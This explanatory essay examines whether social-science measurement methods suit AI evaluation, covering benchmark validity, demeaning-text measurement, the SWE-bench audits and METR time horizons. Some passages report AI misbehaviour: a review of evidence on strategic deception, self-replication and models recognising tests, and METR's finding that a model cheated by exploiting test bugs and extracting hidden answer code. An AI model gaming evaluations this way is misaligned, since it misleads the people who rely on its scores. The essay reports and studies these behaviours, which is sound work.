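# Do social-science measurement frameworks apply to general-purpose AI systems?

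## What a measurement framework is and what could be borrowed

General-purpose AI systems are models, or products built on models, that people can use for many different tasks. The main examples are large language models, which learn from text and produce text. Developers, governments and researchers evaluate these systems to decide whether to release them, where to use them and what to fix. Many of the attributes they want to assess, such as reasoning, bias, personality and harm, cannot be observed directly, and people disagree about what these terms mean. Psychologists, educational researchers and political scientists have spent decades measuring attributes of this kind in people, institutions and countries. Researchers disagree about which of these methods, if any, also work on AI systems.

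The scores of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how the question comes up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its tasks are unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, which ARC Prize designed to test what it calls "agentic intelligence". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what the model retains from one request to the next. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations. With reasoning set to "high" in both cases, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. OpenAI had seen a similar jump with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How two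 settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, turning on two such features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI announced the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the higher Astra figure. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The percentage measures how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, although people can solve every game.

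Neither figure establishes how much agentic intelligence Astra has without further assumptions about what the term means, how the games relate to it and what the harness contributes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses this general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. A measurement framework is a procedure for stating and checking those assumptions.

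### Constructs, lengths and counts

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sorts what evaluators measure into capabilities, such as skill at mathematical reasoning; behaviours, such as reproducing pieces of the training data; and impacts, such as causing users to feel harmed. Many of these are constructs, which are abstract attributes that evaluators can measure only through their effects or components.

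A count is easily mistaken for the construct it is meant to measure. The benchmark GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems and is scored by counting the answers that exactly match the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to distinguish the phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (the word problems) and the metric (exact match). Two people who check the number of matches will agree on it, but they may disagree about whether a high count reflects reasoning or, say, memory of similar problems.

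Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, of which 18.5% targeted reasoning. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That last figure depends on human judgement, which was fairly noisy. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement across the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

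Lengths also depend on conventions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that anyone measuring a person's height has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. Once people agree on this, they can average many readings from an unbiased ruler to get close to the person's height. Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it from income, wealth, education and occupation, and each choice among these depends on an assumption about what status is. If they use income alone, they will underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with a low income, and repeating the measurement won't correct the error.

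### The four levels

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a political science paper, makes the choices in measurement explicit by distinguishing the background concept, the systematized concept, the indicators and the scores. For democracy, the background concept is everything people mean by the word, from free elections to civil liberties to popular participation. A researcher who wants to compare countries has to choose among these meanings, and might count a country as democratic if its government can lose an election and would then hand over power. That explicit definition is the systematized concept. The indicators are the rules for deciding from the historical record whether a country meets the definition, and applying them gives each country a score.

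A colleague who thinks democracy comes in degrees rejects this definition, while one who thinks the coders misread an election result accepts it but disputes the coding. Adcock and Collier want to keep these disputes separate. They also advise scholars to justify a definition by their research goals, since claims about what democracy "really" means rarely settle disagreements.

Wallach and colleagues adapt the scheme to AI. Their version has four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. Four steps link these levels. Their main example is demeaning text about social groups in the output of a system built on a language model.

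Systematization turns the background concept into an explicit definition. The evaluators choose which groups to cover (perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then draw on fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics to find the linguistic patterns that make a text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. For each pattern they define an indicator, a variable that captures some observable property tied to the construct; here it is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. They also specify how the indicators combine, in this case by addition. (Adcock and Collier use "indicator" more loosely, for the scoring procedure as well as the variable.)

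The next step, operationalization, produces the instrument for counting the patterns, which can rely on sociolinguists, members of the groups, crowdworkers or a trained classifier. Human annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot to find out where they disagree. In the application step, the evaluators use the instrument on a sample of outputs. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the outputs come from ordinary use or from people trying to provoke the system. In the last step, interrogation, the evaluators look for evidence that the numbers measure what they are supposed to measure. They often have to return to an earlier step as a result. Wallach and colleagues report a case from their own work in industry in which the list of patterns had left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

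The same levels can be applied to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize breaks agentic intelligence down into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, which partly systematizes the concept. This breakdown does not settle whether a system that keeps its hidden reasoning between moves is more intelligent in this sense or is just getting more help. ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things: how models compare through one minimal interface, and how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. Anyone who wants a single score for Astra therefore has to make a conceptual choice before arguing about the software.

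### The latent-variable model

Adding up patterns makes sense when the observed things define the construct, as certain phrases define demeaning text. With many psychological constructs the theory runs in the other direction. Psychologists suppose that extraversion causes people to agree with statements such as "I am talkative". They represent it as a latent variable, a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes and that they infer from the pattern of observed scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the basic equation, here for a single test item:

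X = α + λξ + ε

X is the observed score, such as a person's answer to "I am talkative" on a scale from 1 to 5. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the person's true level of extraversion. The intercept α is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and it differs between items because some statements are easier to agree with than others. The factor loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when ξ rises by one unit; an item with a loading of zero carries no information about extraversion. The error ε includes everything else that affected the answer, such as a bad mood or a misread word. If α is 3 and λ is 0.8, a person one unit above zero on extraversion has an expected answer of 3.8.

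Height fits the same equation with α = 0 and λ = 1, because a ruler's reading is already in units of height. For extraversion, researchers don't know α or λ in advance and can't observe ξ. They estimate the loadings (λ) from how answers to different items vary together across many people. If they set the variance of ξ to one and assume that the errors on different items are uncorrelated, the covariance of any two items equals the product of their loadings. Suppose three items have covariances of 0.48 (first and second), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.30 (second and third). The square of the first loading is then 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

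The loadings describe how a particular population answers an item, so psychologists test for measurement invariance (roughly, that the item works the same way in every group) before they compare groups. Three scores that rise and fall together for a reason other than the one the researcher has in mind would also yield loadings, so researchers can calculate a value for ξ but must still decide what it represents.

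### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of low reliability: Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, was rated by a statistical model that used changes in students' test scores. It gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Adcock and Collier associate reliability with this kind of random error, but they focus on systematic error, which repetition does not remove. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high, for example, are perfectly reliable. ARC Prize changed the instrument between Astra's two scores, so the gap between them is not a failure of reliability in this sense.

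Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measurement of the intended concept. By 2001 Adcock and Collier had found 37 different adjectives attached to the word. They follow the specialists in psychological testing, who treat the various procedures as sources of evidence for one overall judgement. Wallach and colleagues use seven, which they call lenses:

- Face validity is the extent to which the definition, the instrument and the scores look reasonable to someone who inspects them.
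- Content validity is the extent to which the definition covers the important parts of the background concept and the instrument follows the definition.
- Convergent validity is agreement with scores from other, already validated instruments for the same or a similar construct.
- Discriminant validity is the absence of close agreement with measurements of different constructs, so that a measure of demeaning text does not simply pick up hostile text.
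- Hypothesis validity is the extent to which the scores bear out things that researchers already know about the construct.
- Predictive validity is the extent to which the scores predict related observable facts that played no part in producing them.
- Consequential validity concerns the effects, intended or otherwise, of measuring in this way and of using the results.

Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American healthcare that involves several of these. Hospitals used statistical models to identify the patients with the greatest care needs, who would get extra help, and the models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. The results could easily have looked plausible. But only 18% of the patients one such model identified were Black, which is hard to reconcile with known racial disparities in health and so counts against discriminant validity. Black and white patients with similar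 predicted costs also differed in health, a failure of predictive validity. Black patients had had less access to care, so less money had been spent on treating them for the same illnesses. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed these problems.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that it must be examined again whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context. Comparing one instrument with another can't replace this examination, because two crime-risk scores that both count arrests as crimes will agree with each other whether or not arrests are a good guide to crime.

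### Three things to borrow

A proposal to use social-science methods on AI can mean at least three things. The first is using the procedure for defining and validating a measure, with its four levels and seven lenses. The second is using statistical models such as the latent-variable equation. The third is using the tests that psychologists and educators built for people, along with the constructs those tests were built to measure, such as extraversion or general intelligence.

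Each of these can be used without the others. The measure of demeaning text uses the procedure with no latent variable and no human test. A statistician could fit the equation to the benchmark scores of a few hundred models without defining ξ. A researcher could also give a model a human exam and report the mark without any validation. Sühr and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which compared the model's results on university and law-school admissions tests with the distribution of human scores. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, warn against treating this last practice as the whole of psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. They argue that nobody knows which human constructs AI systems represent, or whether those constructs affect the systems' behaviour as they affect people's.

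There are four positions on which parts of this list to borrow. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, and that evaluators should adopt the procedure. A rival view is that AI systems are machines, which engineers can measure with the methods they use for other computational systems. Sühr and colleagues would keep the procedure and the statistical models but replace the human tests with new ones designed for AI. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes starting from well-supported theories of human abilities, which spell out how a construct such as reasoning relates to others, and revising them where AI systems turn out to differ.

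## The case that evaluating AI is a social-science measurement problem

Wallach and colleagues argue for adopting the social scientists' procedure as follows:

1. The concepts that evaluators want to measure are abstract, people often disagree about their meaning, and they are bound up with people and society.
2. Social scientists have methods for measuring concepts like these. They have used them for over fifty years on subjects such as ideology, democracy and media bias.
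3. Evaluators of AI often skip a step that these methods require. They go from a loose idea straight to a test, which makes it hard to know what the test measures.
4. Evaluators would therefore benefit from learning the social scientists' methods and using them.

The conclusion is about measurement procedure. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. The argument also does not depend on AI systems resembling people, since a sentence that insults women raises the same questions of definition whether a person or a program wrote it.

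The argument depends on the concepts being abstract or disputed. Someone who evaluates a program for reading handwritten digits can count the digits it gets right, with little to debate. Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators of older machine-learning systems met the problem less often. They think it is worse now because people use generative systems for so many subjective tasks. The fifty years of practice are weaker support than they may appear. They show that social scientists have experience with these methods but not how well the methods work, and political scientists still argue about how to measure democracy.

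The argument grew out of earlier work on fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many of the harms caused by statistical systems that organisations use to make decisions about people come from a mismatch between a construct and how a system measures it. One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. According to Human Rights Watch, the system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling month that began when the person applied. Someone who received a £1,000 wage on 30 March and another on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose money they needed.

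Nobody in that case disagreed about what a monthly wage is, so correcting the calculation would solve the problem. Fairness is harder because people have conflicting ideas of what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers who appear to be debating formulas for fairness are really debating values. Jacobs and Wallach want these debates held openly, because mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people the system is most likely to affect.

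### Measuring demeaning text

Wallach and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the example of demeaning text. The team first chooses three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities). It then adopts a published definition, which covers text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

Two readers could still disagree about whether a particular sentence threatens anyone's dignity, so the team has to be more specific. It turns to research on demeaning language and finds five linguistic patterns:

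- equating the group with an animal
- recommending that people treat the group like animals
- equating the group with an object
- describing the group as having the qualities of an object
- equating the group with a disease or disorder

An output's score is the sum of its five counts, and the total for the set is the sum of all the outputs' scores. The definition is now complete, although the team hasn't yet decided who will do the counting.

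Sociolinguists are good at recognising the patterns. Members of the three groups know from experience what demeans them. Crowdworkers are probably the cheapest annotators, but they may need more training. The annotation guidelines also have to cover context. For instance, if someone asks a system why "geezer" is offensive, the system has to use the word in its answer, and the guidelines should specify whether that counts.

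Which outputs to count depends on the purpose. A random sample from ordinary use shows what a typical user is likely to see, if use doesn't change much over time, while provoked outputs are more useful for building protections. If nobody has used the system yet, the team can't just replay users' conversations with an older one, because what a user types next depends on the system's last answer. The team could simulate users instead, but then it has to check that the simulated conversations resemble real ones.

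Suppose the sample consists of three outputs (invented here for illustration):

- A: "Developers over 40 are dinosaurs. At best they're office furniture."
- B: "Don't market this phone to geezers. Geezers never upgrade."
- C: "People with disabilities are inspirational just for coming to work."

Output A equates people over 40 with an animal and with an object, so it scores 2. Outputs B and C contain none of the five patterns and score 0. A colleague might then notice that slurs are missing from the list, and disabled people might object that calling them "inspirational" is missing too. The table gives the scores if the team adds one or both.

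| Output | Five original patterns | Slurs added | "Inspirational" added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The total rises from 2 to 5, although the outputs are the same and the annotators made no mistakes. The change can also affect comparisons between systems. If A came from one system, and B and C from another, the second system's total would go from 0 to 3 and overtake the first's, which stays at 2. But the second system would average only 1.5 per output, so by that measure it would still be less demeaning. The team therefore also has to decide whether to use totals or averages, and whether simple addition is right, since it counts a slur and a patronising compliment as equally demeaning.

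The team could get a total of 3 in two ways. It might have added "inspirational" to its definition and left out slurs, or it might have added both, and a software bug might have dropped the slurs from the sum. Wallach and colleagues mention that an audit could find this kind of bug. A programmer can fix the bug, but a wider group of people should decide whether slurs belong in the definition.

Some of the checks that follow can distinguish these problems. The team could train a classifier to find the same patterns and compare its counts with the annotators'. Both use the same definition, so any difference must come from the counting. But agreement would show little about the definition. With the original five patterns, a perfect classifier and perfect annotators would both give 2, 0 and 0 and miss everything that is wrong with B and C.

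Other checks also test the definition, though a bad result doesn't show where the fault lies. Demeaning text is often hostile, so the scores should overlap somewhat with those from a measure of hostile text. No overlap would be as worrying as a near-perfect match. The team could check whether the scores fit what people already know, for example that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints. It could also check whether high scores predict that the user's request mentioned one of the groups, since demeaning text often appears in answers to such requests.

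Finally, the team should consider the consequences of its measurements. Groups it leaves out may get less attention. Annotators may have to read distressing text for low pay. If a developer uses the scores to suppress outputs, the system may refuse to help disabled people write about their own lives.

### Who can dispute a definition

Suppose the team had skipped the list of patterns, trained a classifier on examples and published only its scores. A disabled person who finds output C demeaning would see that it scored 0. She would not know whether the developers considered such remarks harmless or the classifier had missed this one. To find out, she would need the training examples, the labelling instructions and a fair amount of technical skill. If the team publishes its list, she can read it in a minute and point out what is missing.

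Wallach and colleagues hope that separating the definition from its implementation will let policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities help decide what a term should cover. This is the main practical benefit they claim for the separation, and they accept that people outside machine learning will find it hard to take part in debates about classifiers and scoring rules. The "inspirational" case is real and suggests that outside objections can improve a definition, but it is only one case, and they don't report how often this happens.

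Being able to object to a definition also doesn't give people a say in it. Some disabled people may not mind the word "inspirational", and Wallach and colleagues give no rule for deciding whose view should prevail, so in practice the organisation running the evaluation will usually decide. Wallach and colleagues also expect teams to revise their definitions when something proves too expensive or difficult to count, so a pattern that matters a great deal to the people affected could be dropped to save money. If the team records the change, outsiders can at least see it.

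### What evaluators do at present

The claim that evaluators skip the definition appeared earlier in research on bias. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, as instruments for measuring stereotyping. They found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions.

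Wallach and colleagues return to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and explain that a single score on either benchmark may combine several ideas of what a stereotype is. Both benchmarks define stereotypes in general terms and rely on crowdworkers. The definitions leave open, for example, whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to decide this for themselves and may have decided differently. Blodgett, Olteanu and Wallach co-authored both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

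Bean and colleagues, a separate group of researchers, provide broader evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to discard papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. In a manual check of this step on 50 papers, the model had kept eight of the nine relevant papers and two irrelevant ones. Human reviewers selected the final 445.

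Twenty-nine experts answered a standard list of questions about these papers. Each paper had one main reviewer, and a second person sorted the answers into fixed categories. For 46 papers, two reviewers answered the questions independently, and comparing their answers shows how much the results depend on the reviewer. In the last column below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

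| Finding | Share | Two reviewers gave the same answer | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | 48.8% | 0.32 |
| The paper gives evidence of validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.31 |
| The paper reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported | not reported |

The reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined its subject 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. For a question with two possible answers, the figure corrected for chance is twice the share of matching answers minus one, or 2 × 0.537 − 1 = 0.074. The claim that about a fifth of benchmark papers lack a definition is therefore weakly supported. Reviewers probably had different ideas of how explicit a definition has to be, which is the same difficulty that Wallach and colleagues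 describe in AI evaluation.

The share of definitions that are contested is also uncertain, though it is around half. The main text of Bean and colleagues' paper gives 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix (225 contested and 203 widely agreed) would make it a small majority.

About half of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, though Bean and colleagues were fairly generous about what counted. They accepted, for instance, an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want. Fewer papers (35.2%) compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar things, as the team in the demeaning-text example would. The shortage of statistical tests is probably the firmest of the four findings, since checking whether a paper reports a margin of error takes less judgement. Without one, readers can't tell whether a model's two-point lead reflects a real difference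 or chance.

Bean and colleagues also found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience samples, meaning whatever questions were at hand. They give the example of questions from a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. These questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers.

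The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, and it stops at 2024. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) offer more recent evidence on a related question, what people disclose when they publish a score. They collected over 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic piece of information needed to reproduce the result, such as the settings used to generate the answers. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

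Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The researchers gathered much of this data automatically, so some of the missing information may exist in places their software didn't cover. Poor documentation doesn't make a benchmark invalid, but it often makes validity impossible to check, because readers can't find out what the evaluators did.

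### Validity criteria in a safety review

Concepts from AI safety are at least as hard to define as stereotypes are. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied validity criteria to the evidence that developers could lose control of their systems. The European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI requires an assessment of four systemic risks, including loss of control.

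Uuk and colleagues listed eight properties that could make a system hard to control. These include strategic deception (inducing false beliefs to achieve something), autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself), and situational awareness (the ability to access and use knowledge of itself and its circumstances). The researchers then chose 19 studies of these properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to assess.

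Three authors rated every pair on whether the study measured the property it claimed to measure (construct validity), whether it covered the whole property (content validity) and whether the result was likely to hold outside the experiment (external validity). Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", decided by majority. If any of the three was "insufficient", the evidence counted as "speculative". If none was and at least two were "reasonable", the property counted as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the study's results. Otherwise, it counted as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

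The framework Uuk and colleagues adapted also includes criterion validity, which is agreement with an accepted standard, as when a manufacturer tests a cheap thermometer against a very accurate one. They dropped this criterion because no such standard exists for situational awareness or the other properties. They also left out the consequences of measurement because they were interested only in whether the claims were sound.

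They conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They gave six of the eight properties the same label. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. They did not rate any study "reasonable" for external validity, mostly because the experiments were too artificial.

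Research on situational awareness shows what the criteria can contribute. A model that recognises a question from a public test may have worked out that it is being tested, or it may remember the question from training. Uuk and colleagues found that the studies with positive results did not separate these explanations. Scores on one situational awareness dataset also correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. The study they considered strongest found that models failed its tasks. Evaluators can act on criticism this specific, for example by writing new questions that no model can have seen.

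The overall labels are less dependable. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 ratings, and Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues reply that kappa is misleading when most ratings fall in one category, and 78.7% of these were "proceed with caution". A measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. Their point about the statistic is fair, but raters who choose the middle category this often have not distinguished much between the studies. When Uuk and colleagues worked out what stricter and more lenient raters might have decided, situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

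The review also acknowledges that its rules for combining the ratings could not be validated, because nobody has an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, more than a year before the review came out, so its conclusion about situational awareness is weak evidence about current models.

### Practical objections

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that evaluating AI isn't social science. This objection is about the nature of AI systems, and it leads to the rival view that engineers can measure them as machines. The other objections are about whether the procedure is worth the effort.

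Some evaluators think that current tests "kind of work" and that everyone uses them anyway. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer good enough now that people use AI in so many real situations, and that experts widely recognise the tests' limitations. They present their procedure as a way to standardise measurement, so that people can see when two results are comparable. The problems with existing tests are well documented, but this doesn't show that the procedure would fix them, and they don't compare evaluations that used it with ones that didn't. A developer who only wants to know which of two versions of a model writes better code may find an imperfect test good enough. The reply is more convincing when someone uses a score to support a broad claim, such as that a system is free of bias.

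Other evaluators say they already think about their assumptions. Wallach and colleagues reply that the procedure should then take them little effort, and that writing the assumptions down may reveal some they had missed. This seems largely right, because someone who has thought hard about five patterns may still have missed a sixth, and a colleague can point it out only if the list is written down.

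They respond in only two sentences to evaluators who validate their tests against labelled data, saying that this covers only one narrow kind of validity. Their argument elsewhere in the paper makes the response stronger. No one can directly observe the correct labels for an abstract concept, and people don't all agree on them, so the labels are themselves measurements that somebody has to validate. In the example above, a classifier could match its labels perfectly and still give output C a score of 0 if the people who wrote the labels had the same gap in their definition. Labelled data are enough when the labels aren't in dispute, as with handwritten digits.

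Wallach and colleagues' weakest reply is to evaluators who lack the time, money or desire to talk to social scientists. They say that these evaluators can use the procedure without talking to anyone, although doing so is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. But one of the two main benefits they claim for the procedure is that it lets more people take part. A team that works alone gets a clearer record of its own opinions, which is useful, but it would probably not have learned about "inspirational". Their own example involves choosing and training annotators, writing guidelines, running pilot studies and consulting the groups concerned, and they don't estimate how much time or money this takes. It is also unclear when a team can stop, because they admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, beyond requiring more evidence for more important decisions.

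They concede that changing the whole field would take a lot of work, but reply that any improvement would. They also note that computer scientists have benefited from similar separations before. The designers of the IBM System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s, separated the machine's logical structure from its physical construction, and the internet depends on a separation between protocols and the software that carries them out. The analogy makes the idea easier to understand, but an engineer can run a program to see whether a new machine follows its specification, while no comparable test can show whether a count of linguistic patterns captures what it is to demean someone.

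Wallach and colleagues don't claim that better measurement will necessarily improve how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it. They note that social scientists have repeatedly seen a better understanding of a problem fail to produce better policy. For example, a company could learn that its system's score for demeaning text is 5 rather than 2 and release the system anyway.

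## The case that AI systems are machines and should be measured as machines

The view that evaluating AI isn't social science has some merit, though Wallach and colleagues don't name anyone who holds it. A language model is a computer program. Unlike a psychologist studying a person, an engineer can copy the model, reset it and run it a thousand times on the same question. With enough access, the engineer can also inspect and alter its internal parts.

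Wallach and colleagues reply that measuring concepts so closely tied to people and society is itself a new type of social science. This is a good answer for measuring demeaning text, but a weaker one for measuring how well a model proves theorems. The best arguments for treating AI systems as machines begin with cases like theorem proving, and not all the researchers who make them reject social-science methods.

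### Tasks with checkable answers

A computer can check a formal proof line by line and run a program against a set of tests. If a model's proof passes the check, the model has proved the theorem, and an evaluator can say so without a theory of mathematical reasoning. The evaluator can likewise treat a score of 70 theorems out of 100 as a fact about what the model did. The evaluator is then reporting the observed score, X in the latent-variable equation, without making any claim about the latent variable, ξ.

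Measuring a system's performance on a specific task is enough for many practical decisions. A company that wants to sort its invoices can try several models on last year's invoices, count the mistakes and buy the model that makes the fewest.

People who publish benchmarks usually want to claim more than this. Wallach and colleagues compare two mathematics benchmarks. MATH's creators describe it in terms of "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath's creators refer to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. As with GSM8K, neither description follows from a count of correct answers. Researchers have also found that some scores on mathematical tasks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

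Even checking whether a system regurgitates, or reproduces parts of its training data, requires some decisions. A computer can search for matching text without error, but someone first has to decide how long a match must be. Wallach and colleagues ask whether 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough or 50 are needed, whether a translation counts, and whether evaluators should look at all uses of the system or only at what an attacker could extract efficiently. The answers matter in disputes over privacy and copyright.

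Another difficulty is that systems with the same score can behave very differently. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives an example from robotics. Researchers restricted a controller so that it could only switch its outputs fully on or fully off. It did as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although switching this way can damage real hardware. The example shows that a checkable result can leave out something the user cares about. It isn't an argument for social science in particular, because engineers discovered the problem themselves.

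### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, looks like a good case for checkable scoring. It consists of problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. To pass, the fix must satisfy tests the model doesn't see, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the software still works.

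OpenAI found that many of the tests were faulty. It asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and in 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which developers soon used as a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that this version also had serious faults.

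OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix would fail if it used another name, even though that name wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs when its description included only one, in a mathematical function.

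About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. OpenAI had not audited the problems that o3 solved easily.

Models could also pass the benchmark's tasks by recalling material from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification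 number.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that top score must come from broken ones. Models can pass some broken tasks because the tests cover too little to catch an incomplete fix.

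Most of these faults look like ordinary engineering errors. Guessing the name `get_annotation` is not part of the skill of repairing software. The reviewers could tell what a correct fix would do and see that the tests didn't match it. OpenAI found the problems with the help of software engineers and AI agents, and it didn't need social scientists. Someone who thinks of AI systems as machines can fairly say that bad tests should be fixed by writing better ones.

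Other faults depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its description left out a requirement that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer. A benchmark for following written specifications should leave programmers very little to infer, but one for joining an existing project could require them to learn the project's conventions from the surrounding code. Reviewers also differed over how much a test has to cover. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, and a review led by AI agents marked 200. The two reviews differed most on tests with too little coverage.

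OpenAI points out that programmers originally wrote many of these tests to check one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. The benchmark therefore uses a standard of success that nobody wrote for it. Better engineering can improve the tests, but someone still has to specify what counts as a correct solution.

Memorisation is a different problem, because the tests may work perfectly. A model that remembers a fix still produces code that passes. The score on these 500 problems is misleading only if people take it as a sign that the model can fix problems it hasn't seen, which is how OpenAI and most other developers wanted to use it.

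### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, had to decide what counts as success when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses a set of software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, not by how long the model runs.

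METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
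|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

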